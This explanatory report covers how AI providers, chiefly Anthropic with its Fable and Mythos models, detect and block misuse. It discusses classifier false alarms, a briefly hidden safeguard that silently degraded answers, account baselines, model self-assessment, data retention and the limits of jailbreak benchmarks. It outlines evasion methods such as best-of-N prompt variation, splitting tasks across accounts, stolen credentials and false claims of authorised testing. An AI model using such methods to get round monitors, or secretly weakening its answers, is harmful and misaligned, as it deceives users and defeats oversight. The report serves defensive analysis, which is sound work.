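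Complaints followed within days. *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reported that the relaunched model was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat. Some users thought Anthropic had made the model itself worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, says an outside test showed that the model was unchanged and that the difference came from a classifier that sent the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

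### How far Anthropic relaxed the safeguards

Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written list of what to allow and forbid, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It also asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. After that, Fable 5 could help with lab results, symptoms and school biology, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model. Two new versions of Fable later in the year brought further changes.

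| Change | Reduction that Anthropic reports | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Biology update, August 2026 | About 85% | Biology requests that a weaker model answers instead |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | About 60% | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About 55% overall, 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology | Blocks in early testing across three products, compared with Fable 5.1 |

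The Fable 5.2 figures come from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). They suggest that about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 were in cybersecurity, if cybersecurity and biology accounted for nearly all of them. With that split, reductions of 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology average to the overall reduction of 55%.

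Multiplying the reductions gives a rough estimate of the total change. Cybersecurity blocks would have fallen to 16% (0.4 × 0.4) of their level before Fable 5.1, and biology blocks to 9% (0.15 × 0.6) of their level at launch. The figures cover different products and periods, so the true totals could be quite different. The level of cybersecurity blocks before Fable 5.1 was also probably unusually high, because Anthropic had added the stricter coding classifier in July.

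A classifier can block fewer requests without making fewer mistakes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 60% reduction as fewer false positives in one place and fewer interventions in another. It attributes part of the reduction to letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 often wouldn't do. This rule change helps legitimate users as much as a better classifier would, but it also lets attackers do the same work. Fable 5.1 still sends requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and scans of compiled programs to an Opus model.

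Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If so, the classifier has become better at telling legitimate users from attackers. But Anthropic's figures are all relative to an earlier version, so people outside the company can't tell from them how often false alarms occur. A 60% reduction could leave a false alarm in one session in 50 or one in 5,000.

### What can follow a flag

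The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the service does next. The simplest response is to refuse the request. By default, developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get a refusal with a code that gives the reason, but they can set up an alternative.

When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker Opus model usually answers it instead. The app shows a notice and labels the reply with that model's name. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, cybersecurity requests now go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. These models have safeguards too, so they may also refuse.

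Sending flagged requests to a weaker model works well when the danger comes from the model's ability. A weaker model can explain how vaccines work without giving expert help to somebody designing a pathogen. It does little against harms that require no special ability, since almost any model can write a convincing message that pretends to be from a bank.

The user still gets a worse answer on hard tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened on unrelated tasks. paddo also points out that the switch itself carries a risk, because in Anthropic's tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack succeeded on the weaker model that had taken over.

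If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. They can then edit the message and try again, or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic says editing often helps. It lets a user who phrased something clumsily continue the conversation, but it also gives an attacker another chance to find wording that works.

A second check on flagged conversations harms innocent users the least, because it can clear a false alarm before they notice. Suppose the invented service sends every flagged conversation to another detector with the same error rates, and the two detectors make mistakes independently. About 85 attacks and 784 innocent conversations would still be flagged, so nearly 10% of flags would be correct, up from 0.3%. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because some innocent messages, such as a question about fatal doses, are likely to mislead both detectors.

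The model could also ask a clarifying question. If a programmer asks how to kill a child, the model can ask whether they mean a computer process (programmers call a process started by another one its "child"). The user then has to send one more message. Asking works less well when the doubt is about who the user is, because the model can't check the answer. Many of the hackers whose logs Cisco Talos studied claimed to have permission, and the models complied. It is safer to use the answer to decide what the user is asking for, without treating it as proof of identity.

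Anthropic offers verified access to professionals whose daily work sets off the classifiers. Security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards in their own field but keeps the others. This addresses Wybitul's objection to judging requests by content alone, and it lets Anthropic keep a strict threshold for everyone else. But applicants have to identify themselves and wait for a decision, and a stolen account could give an attacker the same access. Mythos 5.1 was also available only to a set of US organisations when Fable 5.1 launched.

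According to Pogorelec, companies on Claude's Enterprise plan can get part of this access even if Anthropic hasn't accepted them into the verification programme. They can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. Vetting each customer matters less here because the product limits what people can do with the model.

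Ending the conversation is the harshest of these responses. With a permanent refusal like THRD's, a user loses the rest of the conversation after a single false alarm. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some Fable 5 users' sessions stopped mid-task because of harmless biology requests. Attackers lose less, because they can usually open a new conversation and paste whatever they need. When only one flag in 300 is correct, a service has little reason to choose this response unless the possible harm is extreme.

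Anthropic charges users for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. It charges if the request was stopped by a classifier for biology, for copying the model's abilities, or for AI development, but not if it was stopped by one for cybersecurity. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and Anthropic says the charged categories have the fewest false alarms.

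### Should the service tell the user?

For two days in June, Fable 5 had a safeguard that Anthropic had designed to go unnoticed by users. It applied to people building the most advanced language models, for example when they asked about software that trains a model across many computers. Anthropic was worried about speeding up competitors who might not have adequate safeguards.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage in which Anthropic disclosed a silent safeguard, in the long technical document published with the launch. Fable 5 would keep answering, but the system would make its answers less useful, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The launch announcement listed the visible safeguards but not this one.

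There is a reasonable security argument for not notifying users. An attacker who sees a notice after every blocked request can keep changing the request until the notice disappears. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites an automated attack from the UK's AI Security Institute that used this signal to find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. A slightly degraded answer gives the attacker much less information.

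Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic giving a different reason for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false alarms.

Researchers objected strongly. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned". He accepts that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, however frustrating they were, and asks why AI development didn't have a visible filter too.

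A user who sees a notice after a false alarm can complain, reword the request or use another model, but if the safeguard is hidden, they may build on a bad answer without realizing it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that users' complaints helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise, and that a hidden safeguard wouldn't get this feedback. Its scope could also grow without anybody outside the company noticing. The safeguard can even affect people whose requests it never flags. Several AI safety researchers couldn't tell whether their work fell within its scope, and hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

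It is less clear how much security would have improved if users hadn't been told their answers were weakened. One reader of the essay argued that a well-funded attacker would learn to recognise the weakened answers and treat them like refusals, so only ordinary users would be fooled. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's best work on a subject has nothing to compare the weakened answers with. A third reader's experience supports the second reader's view. When this reader asked Fable 5 to check some mathematics in a machine learning paper, the system switched to Opus 4.8, and the answer was good enough that the reader wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

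The essay also asks why, if the hidden method is harder to get around, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Those misuses seem more dangerous than competition from another AI company. Anthropic said it used the hidden method because it needed something quickly, which suggests that the method was partly a substitute for a classifier that wasn't ready.

Anthropic first defended the policy, but late on June 10 it apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other categories. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development. Lambert thought the change didn't fully restore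 the trust Anthropic had lost.

So users got more false alarms but were told about them. That is probably the better trade for most services, because most flagged users are likely to be innocent, and they benefit from being told. A service can also tell users that it blocked a request, and in which category, without revealing the risk score or the words that raised it. An honest user then knows enough to complain. An attacker still learns whether each attempt worked, so the safeguard has to withstand repeated attempts, and the service may need to make them slow or expensive.

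## Can a baseline follow an account across conversations?

An attacker who learns from each refusal can make every new attempt in a fresh conversation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting through, and the chances are independent, 300 variations have a 95% chance of at least one success. A detector that reads the whole account, instead of one conversation at a time, would find 300 near-copies of one request, which few people send. (Businesses do, though, for example when they run the same instructions over thousands of customer emails.)

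An attacker can also split a task across several sessions or accounts so that each one looks innocent. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can work this way, and a service can't detect it by analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data.

A thief who uses a stolen login may write nothing that looks suspicious on its own. Questions about remote access to servers are normal from an IT department but strange from an account that has asked only about invoices for a year. Anthropic says some recent attempts to misuse AI models involved business customers' stolen credentials, whose use is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

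### What the record would contain

An account baseline applies Denning's idea of a user profile to a chatbot. It could record an account's usual subjects, languages, tools, hours and number of requests, and how often its requests set off a check. Suppose a bookkeeper sends about 40 requests each weekday, nearly all about tax and invoices. If the same login sends 900 requests about server access one Sunday, the service can flag the change as suspicious even if each request would pass screening on its own.

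An organisation baseline combines the accounts of one customer. It can reveal a task split across several accounts, and it gives the service something to compare a new employee's account with on the first day. But 900 unusual requests would hardly change the average of a company that sends half a million, so the service also needs the individual baselines. Neither kind of baseline connects accounts that an attacker has opened under different names. To find those, the service has to compare customers with one another and look for signs such as near-identical prompts or shared payment details.

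A departure from the baseline can change how the service treats the next request. On the hypothetical service where one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a flag from Hu and colleagues' detector meant a 0.33% chance of an attack. The calculation multiplies the odds before the flag by the ratio of the two detection rates:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of attacks flagged / share of benign conversations flagged)

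Suppose 1% of conversations on accounts whose behaviour has suddenly changed are attacks. The odds of an attack are 1 to 99 before a flag, and a flag multiplies them by 92.1 / 2.8, or about 33. A flagged conversation now has a 25% chance of being an attack. The service could reasonably use a lower threshold for such an account, or ask the user to log in again, which would take the real bookkeeper a few seconds.

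Anthropic already has a simple version of this. It may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies.

The method can also amplify a detector's mistakes. If a toxicologist's harmless questions set off the detector ten times, the flags may all come from the same error, which would make them much weaker evidence than ten independent flags. A service that lowers the flagging threshold for the toxicologist's account will flag more of the same questions, and each new flag will seem to justify the lower threshold. A baseline that treats frequent flags as normal for this account would avoid the problem, but it would also help an attacker who triggers many minor flags before trying anything serious.

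An attacker can avoid an account baseline by opening a new account, which has no history. A patient attacker can also build a suitable history by spending a month asking the questions a security tester would ask.

### Having the model assess its own conversations

To build such records, a service needs a judgment on every conversation, and using a large separate model for this is expensive. Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic (a different team from Conf-Guard's) instead use the model that has just answered the user. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. The output records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether the model refused. It also includes a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic calls this self-assessment and has used it since June 2026.

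Self-assessment takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation. As a model writes, it stores its intermediate results for the earlier text in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Self-assessment reuses those results and adds only the instruction and a short answer, while a separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation from scratch. AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese article about the method, puts the extra computing at under 2% on real traffic. Anthropic estimated roughly 1% for its probe-based cascade, but that system looks for a few catastrophic harms, while self-assessment also covers crimes such as fraud.

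On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, prompted as a classifier, labeled potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so misuse that neither model flags doesn't count as a miss.

According to AI寒武纪, Anthropic first trained Claude to imitate example assessments written by Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that had read the safety rules. This training counted mistakes only in the assessment, so Claude didn't also learn to imitate harmful replies in the examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments that had the right format, category and refusal status, and a priority close to the one Mythos Preview gave. Claude can therefore learn to miss what Mythos Preview misses. But it doesn't seem to need training on every kind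 of misuse. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, Claude detected the missing kind almost as well as before.

The article also reports that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. A service that answers most of its users with a small model would therefore get much less from this method.

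### What to do with an assessment that comes too late

AI寒武纪 reports that the method did poorly as a live block, with each reply held until the model had assessed it, reducing the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could tell which attempts it had blocked and keep changing their wording. Anthropic therefore runs it silently, groups the flags by organisation every night, and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team.

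Grouping flags by account makes a 1% false-positive rate much more tolerable. Suppose the team reviews any account with at least three flagged conversations in a day. If an innocent user has 20 conversations and the false flags are independent, the chance of a review is about 0.1%. If an attacker also has 20 conversations, and 5 are harmful with a 78% chance each of being flagged, the chance is about 93%. But false flags on the toxicologist's conversations aren't independent. If the system flags 20% of them, the same rule would send the account to the team on about four days out of five, assuming 20 conversations a day.

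Anthropic can partly correct for this by telling the model what is normal for a customer. According to AI寒武纪, an administrator can add a note to the assessment instruction, for example that the customer is legitimately researching vulnerabilities in a particular open-source program. The model then stops flagging work on that program but still flags attacks on anything else. This is more precise than raising the threshold for the whole account, if the note is true.

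The method has found serious misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. In one case, it flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US centre that handles such reports. In September, it helped uncover a group using Claude Code to automate romance scams.

Self-assessment can also improve the checks that run before a reply. Zhang and colleagues say it has helped them improve their other classifiers. If self-assessment flags a conversation that the request classifier passed, a reviewer can decide which was right and add the conversation to the classifier's training data. The next version of the classifier may stop similar requests before the model answers. A service could also use the assessment of the fourth turn to set the threshold for the fifth. But attackers would notice when their requests started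 to fail, so the service would lose some of the benefit of running the method silently.

The main objection to self-assessment is that a manipulated model is judging itself. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that small moderation models understand less but are isolated from the prompt that led the main model to cooperate. If Claude accepts an attacker's claim that a request is part of an authorised security test, it may still rely on that claim when it writes the assessment.

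That doesn't always happen. 新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), another Chinese article, describes a user who claimed to be running a security exercise and got Claude to write ransomware. Claude then gave the conversation the highest priority, 10, and recorded that it hadn't refused. Anthropic chose that example, so it shows only that a model can recognise an attack that has just worked on it. The live-blocking test is better evidence for O'Shei's objection, since more than half the attacks still succeeded when the attackers could adapt to the assessment. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that nothing the model says can override, which seems sensible. A future model that deceived its users could also lie in its assessments, so the method is a poor way to monitor the model's intentions.

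### The conflict over keeping conversations

Many businesses pay for AI with zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and replies after processing them. A service can't compare this week's requests with last week's if it has discarded both. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it therefore began keeping all conversations with Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, even for customers who had zero retention on other models. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

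By default, no Anthropic staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags them, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless an automated system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

A promise that Anthropic's reviewers would rarely read their material wasn't enough for many regulated customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that privacy rules had kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models. Some of these customers may not let outsiders read certain material at all, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

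On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. A customer's conversations can stay in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to review them. Kovacs reported on November 24 that the system had entered public beta (*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 2026).

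In the meantime, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For several months, it presumably couldn't look for patterns across those customers' sessions, which it had said was necessary for effective detection. The June retention policy still applies to non-enterprise users of these models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

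Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The customer can keep the conversations on its own infrastructure, and OpenAI is developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the risk's category and severity. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* dates the start of the rollout to September 22.

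| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the conversations? | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys |
| Who receives a flag? | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, with category and severity going to OpenAI |
| Who can read the flagged conversation? | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
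| Who acts on it? | Anthropic | The customer | The customer investigates, and OpenAI decides on enforcement |

OpenAI makes one exception to zero retention. It keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

The last row of the table matters most when the customer is the attacker. If a thief has stolen a bank's login, the flag should go to the bank, whose staff can cancel the login and find out what happened. But if a company has opened its account to commit fraud, a flag sent only to that company warns the fraudster. The customer with more than 100,000 violations would have been the wrong recipient for its own flags. OpenAI's system handles this case better because OpenAI can still suspend the account. Anthropic still checks individual requests and can choose which customers are eligible, but neither measure replaces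 investigating the customer.

OpenAI's approach has a different weakness, which is that the company may have to decide whether to suspend a customer knowing only that the system found, say, a severe cybersecurity risk. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who considers the design workable but expects verification to be difficult. If the alert is false, the customer can prove it only by investigating and sharing some of the data it wanted to keep private. Gogia also notes that any system that detects behaviour over time has to keep some record of it. Both designs leave the customer to keep that record and investigate alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to use its own staff to handle the queue of alerts.

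### Security against surveillance

The security case for connecting requests is strong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems for identifying dissidents and a network of fake dating apps. It says that sophisticated attackers continually test the company's safeguards. A service learns little about such an operation from one blocked request, and the next request may come from another account.

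Only one of the cases, though, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and the new retention rule covers no others. The rest show that serious misuse also happens on weaker models, where business customers can still have zero retention. The lack of other Fable or Mythos-class cases doesn't show that the rule was unnecessary, because Fable came out less than three months before the period ended and its safeguards may have put attackers off.

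Keeping the data with the customer protects it from the AI company but not from the customer's own managers. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, criticises a workplace monitoring tool that Anthropic launched in the autumn. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards raises a similar concern, because a flag can lead an employer to read an employee's conversations. A false alarm that Anthropic's reviewers would have dismissed might instead go to the employee's manager. Companies already monitor staff for theft and sabotage, but people may tell a chatbot things about their health or their job that they would not put in a work email.

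Self-assessment has angered users for a related reason. 新智元 reports that users protested after Anthropic publicised it, including one who wanted people to decide for themselves what is moral. Users never see the assessment, which the system makes even when Claude refuses. In one example, a refused request received a priority of 5. Recording refused requests helps to find attackers who try hundreds of variations. But if Claude wrongly refuses a nurse, the same mistake may put both a flag and a refusal on the record.

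If a service lowers an account's threshold without telling the user, the user may notice only that the service has become less helpful, and they can't correct a one-sentence explanation they have never read. OpenAI's business customers can investigate an alert and appeal, but their employees may not know about the alert. A service can reduce the harm by letting old flags expire, telling users when their record has led to stricter checks, and having a person read the conversations before it bans anyone based on that record. Telling users would also warn some attackers, so a service might reasonably delay the notice during an investigation, but that is a weak reason for never telling anyone.

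## How far can reported detection rates be trusted?

The detector by Hu and colleagues missed 7.9% of the attacks in its test. Conf-Guard, by Zhang and colleagues, missed 61.6% of one set of human-written attacks when it had to decide before the reply. These figures are almost no help in choosing between the detectors, because the tests have so little in common. The table compares some of the main tests in this field.

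| Test | Unit counted | Share of attacks | Who wrote the attacks | Attempt or success? | Source of the benign conversations | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, synthetic sets, before the reply | Conversation | 50% | GPT or Gemini models | Attempt | The same models | 5% of benign conversations stopped |
| Zhang and colleagues, human-written sets, before the reply | Conversation | 50% | People | Attempt | WildChat | 5% of benign conversations stopped |
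| Hu and colleagues | Conversation | 42% | 55% generated by the team, the rest from existing collections | Depends on the collection | WildChat, UltraChat and others, plus generated hard negatives | Score of 0.5 |
| Shen and colleagues (TurnGate) | Conversation | 50% | A language model | Success | A language model | None: the monitor answers "pass" or "block" |
| Corll | Conversation | 5.5% | Mostly assembled from stock sentences | Attempt | Nearly all WildChat | Score of 0.7 |
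| Cunningham and colleagues, stored attacks | Exchange | Attacks only | Human testers | Success | WildChat, to set the threshold | 0.1% of WildChat refused |
| Cunningham and colleagues, live attacks on the exchange classifier | Query | Attacks only | Paid testers | Success on more than five of eight questions | WildChat, to set the threshold | 0.1% of WildChat refused |

### How each choice moves the result

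A detector allowed to flag 5% of benign conversations can catch many more attacks than the same detector limited to 0.1%. A fixed score threshold makes it hard to rank even two versions of one detector. At a threshold of 0.5, a version of Hu and colleagues' detector with two comparison layers caught 91.3% of attacks and flagged 2.75% of benign conversations, while a version with three layers caught 89.8% and flagged 2.55%. The first may be more accurate, or it may just flag more readily. The team tested five depths on the same 14,038 conversations, and their headline result comes from the version that did best, which probably inflates that result slightly.

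The share of attacks in a test doesn't affect the detection rate or the false refusal rate, but it changes any measure that includes precision, such as the F1 score. Hu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.94 on a test where 42% of the inputs were attacks. If 1% had been attacks, the same error rates would give an F1 score of about 0.39.

Counting successful attacks instead of attempted ones usually makes a safeguard look better, because the protected model may refuse an attack that the detector missed. With Conf-Guard reading each reply, 19.8% of the human-written attacks led to a jailbroken reply reaching the user when Zhang and colleagues used their ordinary target model, and 47.2% did when they used their compliant one. An operator wants to know how well the detector and its own model work together, but it can't apply that result to a different model.

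For a check that runs before the reply, counting attempts makes more sense, but someone then has to decide which message first shows bad intent. In the synthetic sets, the model playing the attacker labelled its own messages, and its instructions required it to label the last one malicious. When three people checked a sample of the turns in this benchmark, all three agreed on 90.4% of them. On the turns where they did not all agree, a detector whose result differs from the label may not be wrong.

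In their training data, Hu and colleagues count a conversation as a jailbreak only if the model gave harmful content, but in the test they kept each collection's own definition. The detector's score may therefore drop when it passes a failed attack, which it was trained to treat as safe.

The choice of attackers can matter more than the choice of detector, since Conf-Guard missed about 2% of attacks by GPT models and about 60% of attacks by people. The choice of benign conversations matters as much. Sheta and colleagues found that a threshold that suited synthetic conversations blocked most real ones. In Hu and colleagues' test, at least 51% of the 8,182 benign conversations were synthetic, including 2,937 from UltraChat and others that the team generated.

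Chance can also distort rates measured on small test sets. One of Zhang and colleagues' human-written sets had 86 benign conversations, so a 5% false alarm rate means about four were wrongly flagged. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 11%.

### Stored attacks and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a detector is to replay recorded attacks. Every detector faces the same messages, and a developer can rerun the test after each update to check that an old weakness hasn't come back. But the people who wrote those attacks were trying to beat a different system, and they can't change their approach when the new detector blocks them.

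Replaying a conversation can also make it less coherent. The human-written collection that Zhang and colleagues used contains only the users' messages, so they had a Gemini model write new replies. A person who wrote "explain the third point" in 2024 was responding to a list that may not exist in the new conversation. The synthetic attackers responded to the target model's actual replies, but they received no feedback on whether Conf-Guard would have stopped them.

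A developer that trains on stored attacks must also set some aside for testing. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe only on exchanges from people whose work had never been used in classifier training. This is stricter than holding back a random sample, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. They also acknowledge that counting alarms late in the reply as detections may understate the attack success rate.

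Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, quotes Anthropic's figure of "over 99%" for Fable 5's new classifier. That figure comes from one known attack and doesn't measure how well the classifier would do against new ones.

An adaptive attacker sees what the detector blocks, changes approach and tries again. Such attackers have eventually got past most of the published detectors that researchers tested against them, including some that did very well on stored attacks. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that no classifier generalises perfectly, so attackers can always exploit the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows, but that good defences can make this very difficult.

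Most detector papers don't test against adaptive attackers. Hu and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker when they define the problem, but they test on recorded conversations and leave adaptive attacks to future work.

Even a low success rate per attempt gives limited protection if attackers can keep trying. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 49 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer, while one who repeats a bad idea may never succeed.

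The cost of a successful attack is therefore a more useful measure against determined attackers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. The estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each under $300. This measure also fits Anthropic's aim of making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, as reported in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). But a cost estimate depends on the testers' skill and tools, and the cost can drop suddenly if somebody publishes a method.

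### What each kind of evidence can establish

Benchmark scores are most useful for comparing detectors run on the same data at the same false refusal rate. They can also help identify a bad detector quickly, since one that misses old attacks is unlikely to stop new ones. Public benchmarks lose value once their contents reach training data, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private. It collects attacks through public competitions in which people try to beat a live system.

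Combined scores need more care. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, using four public tests and an adversarial one of its own. This is a reasonable way to penalise a model that refuses everything. Operators still need separate rates for harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused, because the operator of a children's tutor would weigh these errors differently from the operator of a tool for security engineers.

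Paid red-teaming, in which people earn money for breaking a system, comes closer to a real attack. Developers often report failures per thousand attempts, but hours of work are more informative because an attacker can automate attempts. Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreak for its final system in about 1,736 hours. If testers found such jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one every 580 hours, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in that time. A team of ten could work 580 hours in a week and a half. Finding nothing is evidence that a system is hard to break, but only up to roughly the effort that went into the test.

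In a shadow deployment, the detector runs on real traffic and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. This is the best evidence on how often a detector would interrupt ordinary users, because the languages, subjects and lengths are real. It gives almost no information about missed attacks. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of them, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged conversations to find one missed attack. Attackers also have no reason to change their behaviour, because nothing blocks them. Cunningham and colleagues ran their shadow deployment for a month on a single model, so the flag rate could differ for another model or another time of year.

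Government testers have less reason than a developer to want a good result, and may know more about weapons. The two main bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Cunningham and colleagues thank both, along with FAR.AI, for attacking versions of their system, but don't report what each found. The public learned of CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards through Anthropic. Government testers don't always confirm what a developer hopes, though. UK AISI, for example, successfully attacked Anthropic's classifiers with an automated method.

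A government test covers one version of a system for a limited time, and the public usually can't see the method. Testers also depend on developers for access. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to much more capable future models. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to host monthly meetings with developers to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

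A developer that tests its own system chooses the attacks, the threshold, the comparison methods and when to stop testing. Even an honest developer can make choices that favour its system, and readers don't see the tests it decided not to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

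Outside testing has limits too. FAR.AI tests many developers' models before release. Its head, Gleave, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, decide on their own when to fix problems, and don't guarantee that they will act. An outside tester who sends prompts to a model also can't tell whether the same safeguards cover all of the company's traffic. For example, no attack on the public service would have revealed the 11-month gap in Anthropic's coverage of its contractors. GovAI wrote in a September 2026 paper that embedded assessments allow a deeper look at risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices.

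Developers have to combine all this evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes early work on documents modelled on other industries' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Some developers and outside researchers are also trying to use test results to estimate the remaining risk, accounting for how the safeguards work together.

### What a success rate leaves out

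An attack success rate counts every jailbreak equally. So a detector that misses 20 attacks that yield advice available through a search engine scores worse than one that misses a single attack that yields a new way to break into thousands of companies' servers.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 for a jailbreak that is only informational to CJS-4 for a critical one, with low, medium and high in between. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, one critical jailbreak would be as serious as 125 low ones.

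The level depends on scores for four properties of the jailbreak:

| Axis | What it measures | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Nothing that other available tools can't do | Work at the level of an expert, or a large saving of an expert's time, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
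| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the method into an attack | A lot of work by a skilled user | The model does most of the work |
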